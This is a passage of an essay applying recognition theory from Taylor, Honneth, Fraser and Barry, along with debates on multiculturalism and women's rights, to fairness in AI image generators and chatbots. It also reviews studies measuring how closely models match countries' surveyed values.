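Theorists who share Young's dissatisfaction disagree about what people owe one another besides fair shares. Engelmann and Susser distinguish recognition as respect from recognition as esteem. Everyone has an equal claim to respect as a human being, and a caption that compares people to animals denies them that respect. Esteem is a favourable view of something distinctive, such as a group's history, art or way of life. A chatbot that summarises Yoruba sculpture as "simple carvings" withholds esteem, though it need not deny anyone's humanity.

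The philosopher Charles Taylor gave the best-known history of the two ideas in his 1992 essay *The Politics of Recognition*. Older societies were organised around honour, which only some people can have. Taylor points out that the Order of Canada would be worthless if every adult Canadian received it. Democratic societies replaced honour with dignity, which belongs to everyone and supports equal rights under rules that ignore people's differences. From the late eighteenth century, people also came to believe that each person, and each people, has an original way of being human. This belief supports a politics of difference, in which groups demand acknowledgement of what distinguishes them from others.

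Supporters of the two kinds of politics both appeal to equality and accuse each other of betraying it. Defenders of equal dignity see special rights for a minority as discrimination. Defenders of difference reply that supposedly neutral rules often reflect the habits of the dominant culture, so only minorities have to change. Taylor notes that one can justify preferential hiring as a temporary measure that will eventually let the old rules work fairly. That argument does not support measures meant to keep a culture distinct permanently.

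Taylor argues that misrecognition does psychological harm because people form their identities in dialogue with others, and those who constantly meet a contemptuous picture of themselves may come to believe it. He calls recognition "a vital human need", but he does not think anyone has a right to esteem. In his view, outsiders should presume that a long-established culture has something valuable to teach and study it before judging it, and praise given on demand would be condescending. A developer who followed this advice would make sure that a chatbot could discuss Zulu poetry knowledgeably, but would not instruct it to rank Zulu poetry equal to every other kind.

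The German philosopher Axel Honneth makes recognition the basis of all justice. He argues that people need three forms of recognition to have a healthy relation to themselves: love in close relationships, equal respect in law, and esteem for what they contribute to society. He also counts economic injustice as a failure of recognition. On this view, care workers earn little partly because society places a low value on care.

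Nancy Fraser objects that some economic harms have little to do with how people value one another. In *Social Justice*, lectures from the late 1990s, she describes a skilled white male industrial worker who loses his job when a speculative merger closes his factory, though nobody looked down on him. Axel Honneth replied in their published exchange of 2003 that markets depend on earlier struggles over whose work counts and what protection it deserves. This explains nurses' low pay better than it explains the merger, where it seems to stretch "recognition" to cover almost any economic rule. They disagree less in practice, since Honneth shares Fraser's concern with both redistribution and recognition, according to the University of Regina's course notes *Axel Honneth's approach to social justice* (2006).

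### Fraser's parity of participation

Fraser's own standard is parity of participation, which requires social arrangements that let all adults interact as peers. It has two conditions. The objective condition is that people have enough material resources for independence and a voice. The intersubjective condition is that a society's established cultural values express equal respect for everyone and give everyone an equal chance to earn esteem. Fraser does not include a right to esteem itself, because such a right would make esteem meaningless.

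The laid-off worker shows how the first condition can fail by itself. For the second, Fraser gives the example of an African-American banker on Wall Street who cannot get a taxi to stop for him. A higher salary would not help him. Most disadvantaged groups face both kinds of problem. Women, for example, do much unpaid or badly paid work and also encounter demeaning images of women, and Fraser thinks fixing one of these would not automatically fix the other.

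Nancy Fraser argues that people suffer misrecognition when law, professional practice or everyday custom treats them as less than full partners, whether or not they feel inferior. Taylor and Honneth, by contrast, rest the case on psychological damage. Under Fraser's account, people don't have to prove psychological harm, and nobody has to police what others think. Her argument also does not depend on a theory of how identities form. A Ugandan who laughs at a generated picture of thatched huts in Kampala could still have a complaint if schools and newspapers keep using such pictures, but she would need evidence of that use. Studies that ask people only how a picture makes them feel do not provide it.

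Parity of participation differs from statistical parity, despite the similar name. Fraser (2007), in *Feminist Politics in the Age of Recognition*, contrasts her standard with a French law that requires women to make up half the candidates on electoral lists. She writes that parity is "not a matter of numbers". She says that some Communist countries came close to equal numbers while women there remained far from equal standing. She accepts that a severe shortage of women in a legislature usually indicates a problem, but leaves open whether a quota is the answer. Her standard also concerns the opportunity to take part rather than participation itself, so the Amish may withdraw from the wider society as long as their children can acquire the skills to join it later.

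A bank could approve men and women at identical rates and still have a chatbot that addresses every question about a couple's mortgage to the husband. The bank would satisfy statistical parity but fail Fraser's standard. Equal standing may be part of the moral case for equal approval rates, but the rates do not measure it.

A claim for recognition has to pass two tests. The claimants must first show that established norms deny them parity with other groups, as marriage laws that excluded same-sex couples did. They must then show that the practice they want recognised does not deny parity to some of their own members. Suppose a religious association asks the maker of an image generator to stop drawing its teachers in comic robes, and also never to draw a woman as a teacher, although some women in the community do teach. The request about robes probably passes both tests if people use the pictures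 to mock the community. The request about women fails the second test because it denies parity to women within the community.

Fraser also argues that the remedy should fit the harm. A group that outsiders always see as exotic may need them to stop exaggerating its differences, so the generator should show its members in ordinary clothes. A group that outsiders overlook may need its distinctiveness acknowledged. Sometimes the dominant group's habits need to be identified as particular to that group. A generator could do this by labelling its default picture of a wedding "a wedding in the United States", so that viewers don't take it to represent weddings in general.

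In *Unruly Categories*, Young argued that Fraser separated the economy from culture too sharply, since the economy's material effects are bound up with culture. She also argued that Fraser's framework creates dilemmas that political movements do not face. Fraser, however, treats distribution and recognition as two ways of looking at any practice, not as separate parts of society. This answers much of the objection, because the same events can involve both.

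An example in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025), taken from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook, shows the advantage of using both perspectives. A study of Uber attributed the pay gap between male and female drivers to experience, speed and location, not to discrimination by the algorithm or customers. But harassment by customers may drive women off the platform before they gain experience, and fear of violence may keep them out of lucrative areas. Some likely causes of the pay gap therefore lie in how people treat women.

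### Whether accurate depiction is enough

Engelmann and Susser apply Fraser's standard to generative AI. They hold that a depiction is unjust if it helps keep people from taking part in society as peers. Inaccuracy can be a sign of this, as when a model describes a minority entirely through the majority's ideas about it. But some errors don't lower anyone's standing, and a depiction can lower a group's standing even when every detail is correct. On this view, a developer who only makes depictions more accurate may leave the injustice in place.

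Engelmann and Susser support this conclusion with three arguments. The first is that accurate results can repeat unjust facts. Their example comes from Safiya Noble, a scholar of search engines, who found in work published in 2013 that image searches for doctors returned mostly men and searches for nurses mostly women. Engelmann and Susser call these results more or less accurate for the United States at the time, but think the results arguably reinforced an association between women and lower-status work.

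The example is not a clear case, because around a third of American doctors were women at the time. A page of results with one woman in ten would have been inaccurate, and correcting it would have helped. A better test is a page that matches the workforce exactly. Whether such a page lowers women's standing depends on how it affects viewers, and the evidence on that is suggestive at best. The argument therefore shows that an accurate depiction can be unjust, but not how often this happens.

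Images that depart from the workforce figures are also less misleading than one might expect, since male nurses exist and a picture of one is not false. Engelmann and Susser accept that anyone who favours deliberately unrepresentative output must weigh its benefits against reliability and trust.

Engelmann and Susser also argue that somebody has to decide what counts as an accurate depiction of a group, and that asking the community does not take this power away from the company. The company still chooses whom to invite, what they may discuss and whether their answers change the model. Even so, Engelmann and Susser value participation, partly because it exposes political choices that a claim to accuracy would hide.

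This is a serious problem for contested matters, such as how a devout family ought to dress, but a small one for plain errors. Nobody needs special authority to point out that a poster for Bangladesh's Language Day should not be in Hindi. The argument also applies to parity of participation, so a developer who replaces accuracy with justice as a goal still faces the problem, because somebody must decide whether a picture has lowered a group's standing.

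The last argument is that cultures have no fixed boundaries. People migrate, marry across groups and argue about their own traditions, so any official description favours one side. Training on human feedback can make this worse, because raters usually compare pairs of outputs and the developer turns their judgments into a single numerical reward. Recruiting raters from more groups does not help much if the calculation averages away their disagreements.

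A depiction of a culture can be wrong even if the culture's boundaries are vague. A leprechaun hat at an ordinary Irish birthday party is a mistake wherever one draws the boundary of Irish culture. But the argument does rule out permanently training a model towards a single fixed portrait of a culture. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition* lists this freezing of identities first among the criticisms of recognition theory, and Fraser's *Rethinking Recognition* proposes an account meant to avoid it.

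Fraser's account of recognition can answer the objection that a group without boundaries has no standing to defend, because it concerns how institutions treat people and not the essence of their culture. A taxi driver who ignores the banker does him an injustice even if the driver cannot define blackness correctly, and a critic can object without a correct definition too.

### Standing as one more good to distribute

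A defender of distribution can accept Young's examples and say that standing is another good to be distributed. Rawls counted the social bases of self-respect among the goods a just society must share out fairly. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka treats access to an intact culture similarly. The approach is attractive for AI because developers already know how to compare shares. They could measure how often a model demeans each group and reduce the differences.

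Fraser replies that calling recognition a good to distribute solves nothing if the change is only verbal. It would make every failure of recognition a failure of distribution by definition, and hide the cases where remedies for the two conflict. She allows that recognition might really be reducible to distribution, but says nobody has yet managed to reduce it. Kymlicka comes closest, but she thinks his proposal suits a country with several distinct national cultures better than one where groups overlap. Taylor adds that the proposal may help people who now live in a threatened culture but does not justify measures to ensure that the culture survives for generations, which many French-speaking Canadians want.

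Suppose an image generator demeans every group in 5 per cent of its pictures. The shares are equal, but everyone has reason to complain. The distributive theorist can answer that everyone should have respect in full, so every group still gets too little. That is a fair answer, but to apply it, the theorist has to decide which pictures are demeaning, and that requires a view about what it means to treat people as equals. Kong argues similarly that distributive equality does not explain why it is wrong to rank people as superior and inferior, and recommends combining it with equality in social relations.

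The dispute therefore matters less for measurement than for remedies. A city could usefully record how often taxis drive past black passengers. But if it responded by paying the banker each time this happened to him, it would compensate him for the loss without getting taxis to stop for him.

### Barry's case for the same rules

The British political theorist Brian Barry, an egalitarian who favoured far more redistribution, rejected much of the politics of difference in *Culture and Equality* (2001). For him, equal treatment means that everyone has the same rights and faces the same choices. People with different beliefs will choose differently. A rule is not unfair merely because some find it harder to follow, since nearly every law burdens some people more than others.

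Barry argued against exemptions such as those that allow Sikhs to ride motorcycles without a helmet, though he accepted a few on practical grounds. He thought that a rule should normally apply to everybody if the reason for it is strong, and that if the reason is weak enough to allow an exemption, perhaps nobody should have to follow the rule. He also thought that a state could not affirm all cultures as equally valuable, because cultures include beliefs that contradict one another. And he feared that campaigns over culture would divide people who might otherwise unite to reduce poverty. Fraser similarly warns that struggles for recognition may be displacing struggles over economic inequality.

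The best reply, which Taylor attributes to defenders of difference, is that the common rule may itself be the majority's custom. In Fraser's example, a mostly Christian country holds an election on a Jewish holiday. Everyone has the same right to vote that day, but observant Jews cannot easily use it. Her remedy is to change the date. Barry could accept this too, because the new date would apply to everyone, and a better general rule can often make a special right unnecessary.

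Barry's principle is useful for a developer because it allows different pictures under a single rule. For example, "Draw weddings as people hold them where the user lives, unless the user asks for something else" treats Finns and Nigerians alike while giving them different pictures. The principle counts against special treatment, such as tripling one group's share because of its history. But it offers little protection if the common rule is to reproduce whatever the training data contain, because that rule favours the people who produced most of the data.

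### Enforcing a standard that has no number

An engineer can test whether a ratio is above 0.8, but has no comparable test for parity of participation. Fraser says that the standard cannot be applied mechanically and that people must apply it through democratic debate. Engelmann and Susser agree, and add that experts cannot decide how to apply it behind closed doors. A critic may reasonably worry that a company could then claim to respect equal standing with no test that it could fail.

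Misrecognition can be shown without calculating a score. Fraser describes it as "externally manifest and publicly verifiable", and a discriminatory marriage law fits this description. Courts also enforce standards that nobody can reduce to a formula, such as the duty to take reasonable care. But a court can hear both sides, reach a decision and order a remedy. A public debate about image generators has no comparable way to end, and Engelmann and Susser do not say which body should decide.

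Fraser also notes a circularity, since a fair debate requires people who can already take part as peers, which is what the debate is supposed to bring about. She denies that the circle is vicious, because taking part in a practice differs from taking part in criticism of it. Her reply works for a group that has poor access to jobs but a strong press. A small, poor community may have neither, and its complaint about an AI generator will probably go unheard however open the discussion is.

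Some groups may not want to join the discussion on these terms. A people that wants authority over its sacred images, for example, is asking for more than an equal voice in a debate that others will decide. Elliott, in *Participatory Parity and Indigenous Decolonization Struggles*, argues that Fraser's standard is an effective way to challenge exclusion and hostility in the public life of settler societies, but has reservations about how well it can oppose the subordination of Indigenous peoples' own norms.

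The standard is therefore better suited to reviewing complaints than to certifying a product. A regulator could require a company to measure stereotypes and missing groups, publish the results, and respond before an independent panel to objections from the people depicted. The panel would treat the measurements as evidence and would have to explain its decisions. The drawbacks are that this process would be slower than a numerical test and less predictable for the company.

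### Six answers to "draw a nurse"

Suppose a user asks an image generator to "draw a nurse" without saying what the picture is for. In the user's country, 90% of nurses are women, but the generator draws a woman 99% of the time. None of the philosophers wrote about such a request, so the table shows what their principles seem to imply.

| View | What the generator should draw |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Women in about 90 of 100 pictures, with realistic uniforms and equipment |
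| Equal shares | Women and men in about 50 pictures each |
| Taylor | Nurses whom real nurses would not find demeaning, in settings familiar to the user |
| Honneth | Nurses doing skilled work that deserves esteem |
| Fraser, with Engelmann and Susser | Whatever weakens the link between women and lower-status work |
| Barry | Whatever a common rule for all jobs and groups produces, with equal obedience to stated requests |

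Equal shares are not obviously the right answer, because it is unclear which good an image generator distributes. If the good is appearing in a respected profession, men are underrepresented in pictures of nurses and women in pictures of doctors, so a developer should consider both jobs together. If the pictures make nurses look ridiculous, a larger share of them benefits no one.

Fraser's principle leads to the most demanding answer. She links the low pay of service jobs with the belief that "women's work" needs little intelligence or skill. A generator could reinforce that belief even if it drew 50 men and 50 women, for example by showing the men running a ward and the women plumping pillows. It could also do some good while drawing 90 women, if they were calculating doses and challenging a doctor's mistake. Honneth would approve of those pictures too, though he would see the esteem they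 express for nursing as part of the argument for better wages. Young would add that users should have some say in the default, since the company's power to set it is a question of justice.

Under Barry's approach, a user who types "draw a male nurse" or "draw a nurse in a headscarf" should get what they asked for as reliably as anyone else. The approach is less helpful when the prompt leaves gender open. "Follow the workforce" and "use equal shares" are both general rules that apply to every job, and Barry's principle gives no reason to prefer either.

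None of these theories refutes the case for showing a roughly even mix of men and women when a prompt for pictures of nurses gives no purpose, or for matching workforce shares when the user wants to show who works in the country's hospitals. Fraser's standard supports varying the pictures but doesn't determine either proportion. The work the nurses are shown doing probably matters more than the proportions, and a developer can show them doing skilled work without deciding which proportions are right.

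## Matching local values, and equality within a culture

A recently married nurse asks a chatbot whether she should give up her job, as her husband's family expects. What counts as good advice depends on values. Under value matching, the chatbot would follow the views that surveys find common where she lives, even though she may disagree with most of her neighbours.

### Comparing a model's answers with a country's

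Much of this research follows the method of *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. One of the questions is whether men make better business executives than women.

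A researcher puts each question to a model and records the probability of each answer. The researcher then works out what share of a country's respondents gave each answer, and compares the two sets of figures. Durmus and colleagues scored each question as

similarity = 1 − √JSD(model, country)

and averaged the scores. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which AP-Bench also uses for invented characters. A similarity of 1 means that the model's probabilities match the country's answers exactly.

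The study's Anthropic model gave answers most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Asking the questions in Russian did not bring its answers closer to those of Russians. The model also favoured single answers far more strongly than any country's public did. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent, although 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians had chosen it.

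The Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores the order of the answers, so it treats "agree" as no closer to "strongly agree" than to "strongly disagree". Many later studies therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale the answers would have to move to match. If everyone in a country answers "agree" on a four-point scale and the model always answers "strongly agree", the distance is one step out of a possible three, or 0.33.

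### Adjusting the answers by prompt or by training

The easiest way to adjust a model to local values is to name a country in the prompt. Durmus and colleagues asked their model about sex between unmarried adults, and it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 per cent. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, the figure rose to 73.9 per cent, and its response referred to traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. Only about 31 per cent of Russians in the survey had given that answer, so the prompt had made the model overshoot Russian opinion and reproduce a stereotype of it.

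The wording of such a prompt matters a great deal. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models and tried several ways of naming a country. For GPT-5.4, the average gap between the model's answers and the survey results was about 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stating that the user came from the country hardly changed this. Asking the model to answer as a person from the country reduced the gap to 0.31, and asking it to predict such a person's answer reduced it to 0.27. Prediction also worked best for two of the other three models. A model can thus contain roughly accurate information about what people in a country think without using it when one of them asks for its opinion. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether it should use that information.

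A developer can also train a model towards a country's answers. One technique, which Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance*, adjusts the probabilities that the model gives to the first word or symbol of its answer. Training reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which can be written as

KL = Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the share of people who chose answer *i* and *qᵢ* is the model's probability for it. If 70 per cent of a country agrees with a statement and the model is evenly split, the divergence is 0.12. It falls to 0 when the model's probability of agreeing reaches 70 per cent. This teaches the model how divided a country is, as well as which side is larger.

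Training can move a mismatch from one group to another. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared three small open-weight models with 63 groups defined by country, sex, age and education. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, matched Chinese people worst, so a locally developed model does not necessarily match local values. The researchers then trained a Polish model, Bielik-11B, on survey answers from the five groups it matched worst. Its measured mismatch fell by 16.8 per cent, and the match improved for all five groups. But the worst-matched groups were now elderly Chinese people instead of elderly Americans. A developer who checked only the groups in the training data would have missed this change.

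### How closely newer models match

Recent models match a country's broad values fairly well when the prompt names the country. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, placed four models' answers for 40 countries on a two-axis map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with economic and physical security to an emphasis on tolerance, gender equality and participation. With no country in the prompt, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey position. Naming the country cut this distance to between 0.15 and 0.24.

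Models often match the values a country held several years ago. The survey position closest to a model's answer was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, depending on the model, and putting the year in the prompt did not help. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced 45 to 68 per cent of the typical change. The latest surveys are themselves several years old, so advice matched to local values could be about a decade out of date. This matters most where opinion about women's work or marriage is changing quickly.

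Models do worse on everyday norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' estimates with survey results for 150 scenarios. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. These results may differ from Daryani and colleagues' because people have written far more about how countries differ on religion and authority than about small points of behaviour.

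A model can also match a country's values by accident. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that ten older models gave similar, middling answers whichever of 20 countries they were supposed to represent. India appeared to be the best-matched country only because Indian values are close to the global average on the survey used. To correct for this, the researchers divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' distance from that country. The United States then ranked first with a ratio of 1.99, followed by Germany with 1.13.

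Parity can also test how well a model matches local values. Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, define "cultural group parity" as equal accuracy across cultural groups. They divide a model's accuracy for each group by its accuracy for the group it serves best. If a model judges etiquette correctly in 80 per cent of cases from English-speaking countries, its best group, and 60 per cent from African ones, the ratio for the African group is 0.75. Parity is a reasonable demand, because a chatbot that understands only some countries' manners serves people elsewhere poorly. But each group in the test is a set of countries, so a model could reach a ratio of 1 and still know only the manners of each country's majority.

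### Whether survey answers predict behaviour

Survey tests are a useful guide to advice only if a model's answers are stable and fit what it does elsewhere, and there are good reasons to doubt both. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten value questions to 12 models, repeating each question with different random seeds and with 30 versions of the prompt. They then calculated

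noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between prompts) / variation between models

Above 1, the noise is larger than the differences a researcher hopes to detect. This happened in 49 of 117 usable model-question pairs (42 per cent). Changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model as far on the cultural map as the distance between some countries. The general Western lean held up, since all ten models that could be placed fell on the side of tolerance and self-expression. The evidence for this general lean is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one model's exact position.

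In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that changing the order of the answer options, or requiring a number instead of words, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. They also had models choose between job applicants' cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, and found that the models' choices were unstable as well. Daryani and colleagues' results are less exposed to this problem because they asked each model to estimate how a whole population would answer, and earlier research found that format less sensitive to wording.

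Even stable answers might not predict conduct well. For *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about values and then 3,000 dilemmas based on Reddit posts. The correlation between the values a model stated and the values behind its choices averaged only 0.32. It was 0.41 for 47 Americans who did similar tasks, so people are not much more consistent. But the models' choices in the dilemmas were almost perfectly correlated with one another, whether the developer was American or Chinese, while some pairs of people had nearly opposite priorities.

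Even when a prompt names a country, a model's choice of action can conflict with the values it states. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models about 56 values in 12 countries, then had them choose between two actions for each value. For example, GPT-4o-mini rejected "social power" as a value in matters of health in Nigeria but chose the action that expressed it. Several of the models were less consistent for African and Asian countries than for Western ones. These models are old, but the finding is a good reason to test models' advice directly.

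### An audit of personal advice

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in early 2026. Each model received ten dilemmas, all ending with "What should I do?", from simulated users from Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany, the United States and Japan. For every country except the United States, each dilemma had three versions: in the local language, in the local language with the country named, and in English with the country named. The audit collected 840 responses.

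Two other language models rated each response from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata subtracted a score for the country's own values, taken from the World Values Survey. A positive gap means the advice was more individualist than the country's values as measured by the survey.

The average gap was +0.76. It was largest for women's careers after marriage (+1.85) and arranged marriage (+1.80), followed by unhappy marriages (+1.44). It was negative for a worker who wanted to challenge a manager (−0.26), where the models tended to advise caution. By country, the gap was +1.85 for Nigeria and +0.82 for India. It was −0.43 for Japan, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of Japan as group-minded.

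The gaps of +1.85 and +1.80 are poor evidence of how far the advice was from local opinion, because the survey figures behind them have serious problems. The audit lists question 75 as its source for attitudes to women's careers and question 45 for attitudes to divorce, which it also uses for arranged marriage. In the survey's questionnaire, question 75 is about confidence in universities and question 45 is about respect for authority. If the audit used the data under those numbers, then for its largest gaps it compared advice on marriage and work with opinions about something else. The scaling is also odd, because China scores exactly 1 on one item and Mexico exactly 5, which under the stated method would require every respondent in the country to have given the same extreme answer.

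The ratings of the advice don't depend on the survey. One of the rating models scored the advice's emphasis on personal autonomy at about 4.6 out of 5 on average, with high scores for every dilemma. The models giving advice did adapt somewhat, since the individualism score was 4.23 for the American version and averaged 3.71 when an English prompt named one of the other countries. Human raters from those countries might have scored the responses differently, and the two rating models agreed only moderately with each other.

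Even a perfect measurement of the gap wouldn't settle whether it should be zero. In the dilemma about women's careers, the user writes that she doesn't want to give up her career. The audit counts advice to keep it as individualist, and therefore as a departure from local values, even though that advice respects her stated wish. In another dilemma, a doctor has recommended therapy for severe anxiety and the family is pressing the user not to go, so closing the gap could mean siding with the family.

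The critics of individualism in the audit still have a point about the quality of advice. "Follow your heart" is bad advice for someone who would lose her home and her children's school fees by following it. A good adviser would help the nurse work out what she would lose by refusing, who might support her and whether the family would accept a compromise. This takes detailed local knowledge, but the adviser doesn't have to share the family's view of what she owes them.

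### When models accept limits on rights

Human rights are the most common candidate for a standard that local opinion should not override. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, March 2026) reports how eleven models treat them. GPT-4.1 wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and translation into seven more languages brought the total to 1,152. GPT-4.1 also rated each response from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

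Most models endorsed restrictions on rights more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. They were more willing to limit economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, than civil and political ones, such as a fair trial. Severe restrictions also got more support after a natural disaster than during civil unrest. Endorsing a restriction is sometimes reasonable, as when evacuating a flooded town limits freedom of movement, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights allows some limits for public order and general welfare.

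The effect of language is harder to justify. A user who writes in Hindi has not asked for a weaker defence of her rights, and the study gives no evidence that Hindi speakers want one, so a developer could not honestly present this difference as respect for local values.

The models were also easy to steer. Average scores in English were 3.1 points higher with a one-sentence instruction to defend government authority than with one to defend individual rights, on a scale that spans four points. Claude Sonnet 4 moved least and stayed at 2.4 even when told to defend authority. A government or company could make most of the others more obedient with a single sentence and describe the change as cultural adaptation.

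### A country where 70 per cent would put men first

One World Values Survey question is whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Suppose 70 per cent of people in a country agree and 30 per cent disagree. The table uses the similarity score of Durmus and colleagues to compare three chatbots.

| Chatbot | Answer to "Should men have priority?" | Similarity to the country |
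|---|---|---|
| Adopts the majority view | "Yes" every time | 0.59 |
| Reproduces the split | "Yes" 70 times in 100, "no" 30 times | 1 |
| Describes the disagreement | Explains that most people agree, that many do not, and why | None, because it picks no answer |

A chatbot that answered at random would score 0.83, well above the one that adopts the majority view. The score measures how closely a chatbot's answers match a population's, which is what a researcher simulating a survey needs, but not whether any single user got a good answer.

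A chatbot that reproduces the split gives each person seeking advice an answer picked at random, even though the approach sounds even-handed. Two sisters could ask the same question and get opposite answers for no reason connected with their lives. A chatbot that always gives the majority view is consistent, but it ignores the views of three people in ten.

Describing the disagreement is the best of the three when a user wants to know what people think. The usual tests do not reward it. Wedgwood and colleagues, for example, left out responses in which a model hedged. A neutral summary can also make discrimination look like one reasonable option among several. A developer can reduce this risk by having the chatbot add what the law requires and how the rule affects women who need work. If the user asks for the chatbot's own view, it can state one and make clear that many people in the country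 disagree.

Suppose an employer buys a hiring tool that acts on the majority view. One hundred men and 100 women apply for 60 jobs, and all are equally qualified. The tool fills every job with a man, so the selection rates are 60 per cent for men and 0 for women. A tool designed to reproduce the public's split of opinion might put men first for 70 per cent of the jobs and divide the rest equally between men and women. It would hire 51 men and nine women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's would be 0.18, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

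Both tools violate statistical parity. They also violate equality of opportunity and individual fairness, because they give women a lower chance of a job than equally qualified men. Someone who rejects statistical parity could therefore still object to them. The same survey figure can be indefensible as a hiring rule but useful as information, because a chatbot that accurately reports the majority's opinion harms nobody's chances of a job.

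### Okin and Kymlicka on groups and their members

Political philosophers had a similar argument about governments and minority cultures long before chatbots. In a 1997 essay, *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, Susan Moller Okin warned that special rights for cultural groups could strengthen the men who dominate them. Her opening example was France, which in the 1980s quietly let immigrant men bring in several wives. Officials accommodated a culture without finding out what these women wanted. Some of the wives later told journalists that polygamy was barely tolerable in their countries of origin and unbearable in cramped French flats.

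Okin thought that defenders of group rights gave too little attention to differences of power within groups, especially in the home, where families teach girls what to expect. She still wanted governments to consider minorities, but to hear from a group's less powerful members, particularly younger women, before granting it any rights. Other philosophers have extended her argument to religious dissenters, gay people and lower castes, whom they call minorities within minorities.

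A survey average, much like a meeting with a group's leaders, can hide disagreement within the group. In the example, the 70 per cent could be made up of 85 per cent of men and 55 per cent of women. A chatbot matched to the national figure would give men's opinions the same weight as women's on whether women may work. Matching it to women alone would not solve the problem, because the chatbot would still tell the other 45 per cent of women that they should give way.

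Even if most women agree with the rule, their agreement is weak evidence that it is fair, because people adjust their hopes to what seems possible. A woman who agrees with a general statement in a survey also has not agreed to lose a particular job, and she cannot agree on behalf of her neighbour. Some may still argue that outsiders should not object to a rule most women accept. This argument has some force, since it is insulting to assume that women who hold traditional views cannot think for themselves.

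Will Kymlicka, who defends minority rights as a liberal, distinguishes external protections, which shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, from internal restrictions, which limit the freedom of the group's own members to question or change its practices. He supports many external protections, such as land rights and language rights, and opposes internal restrictions. A community that asks a developer for a chatbot in its own language, or for its sacred songs to be left out of the training data, is seeking external protection, but one that asks for a chatbot that tells its daughters not to study is seeking an internal restriction. Fraser's test within groups would give the same result.

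Okin objected that Kymlicka's original test covered formal denials of rights but not pressure inside families, which is rarely stated as a rule. Kymlicka agreed that internal restrictions should include such pressure. This matters for chatbots because if all the advice women get is to stay at home, it can keep them from working without a ban.

Chandran Kukathas, a more libertarian philosopher, would leave groups alone as long as their members are free to leave. On this view, a developer could offer a traditional chatbot to anyone who wanted one, because users could switch to another. Okin answered that a right to leave does little for a girl without schooling or money whose whole family lives inside the group. Switching chatbots is much easier than leaving a community, so Kukathas's argument is stronger for chatbots than for communities. It still fails where a husband or father controls the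 phone and its settings. A reasonable compromise would let users choose a religious or traditional adviser for themselves but not for another adult.

### The charge of imposing Western values

A relativist can object that equal rights to work are simply the values of the people who built the chatbot. The American Anthropological Association raised a similar objection in 1947, while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration, when it warned against a statement of rights based only on the values of Western Europe and America. The objection has some support, since chatbots' default answers do lean towards Western opinion, and most of their users outside the West had no say in this.

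But support for women's equality is not uniquely Western. Hansa Mehta, an Indian delegate, helped to change the Declaration's opening from "all men" to "all human beings". Nearly every state has since ratified the UN's 1979 convention on discrimination against women, many with reservations. The United States is among the few that have not. Until 1977, West German law allowed a wife to take a job only if it was compatible with her duties in marriage and the family. The 30 per cent in the example are also local people, and a developer who treats them as Westernised is taking sides in a disagreement within their own culture.

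The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri argued that Okin judged other traditions from the outside and overlooked Muslim women who argue for equality from within Islam. This is a good criticism of how some outsiders argue, and it is useful for chatbots as well. A devout user may find an argument from her own scripture more useful than one from a UN convention, and a chatbot can offer it without changing its conclusion about women's rights.

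Universalists sometimes claim too much as well. A right to equal treatment at work doesn't settle how often adults should visit their parents or whether a couple should meet through their families. An arranged marriage that both people freely accept violates nobody's rights, and a chatbot that treats it as a misfortune is imposing a preference. On such matters, a chatbot can reasonably let local values guide its advice, as long as users can say they don't share them.

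A person's country is a poor guide to their opinions. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite research in which traits such as gender, age and education explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in people's answers on most subjective tasks. A chatbot that assumes a Nigerian woman holds the average Nigerian opinion will often be wrong about her, but it can ask her what she thinks.

### Two official texts that ask for both

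UNESCO's member states endorsed both aims when they adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. It calls for respect for cultural diversity and for AI services with locally relevant content in many languages. It also calls on those who build and use AI to avoid discriminatory outcomes, and includes a chapter on gender.

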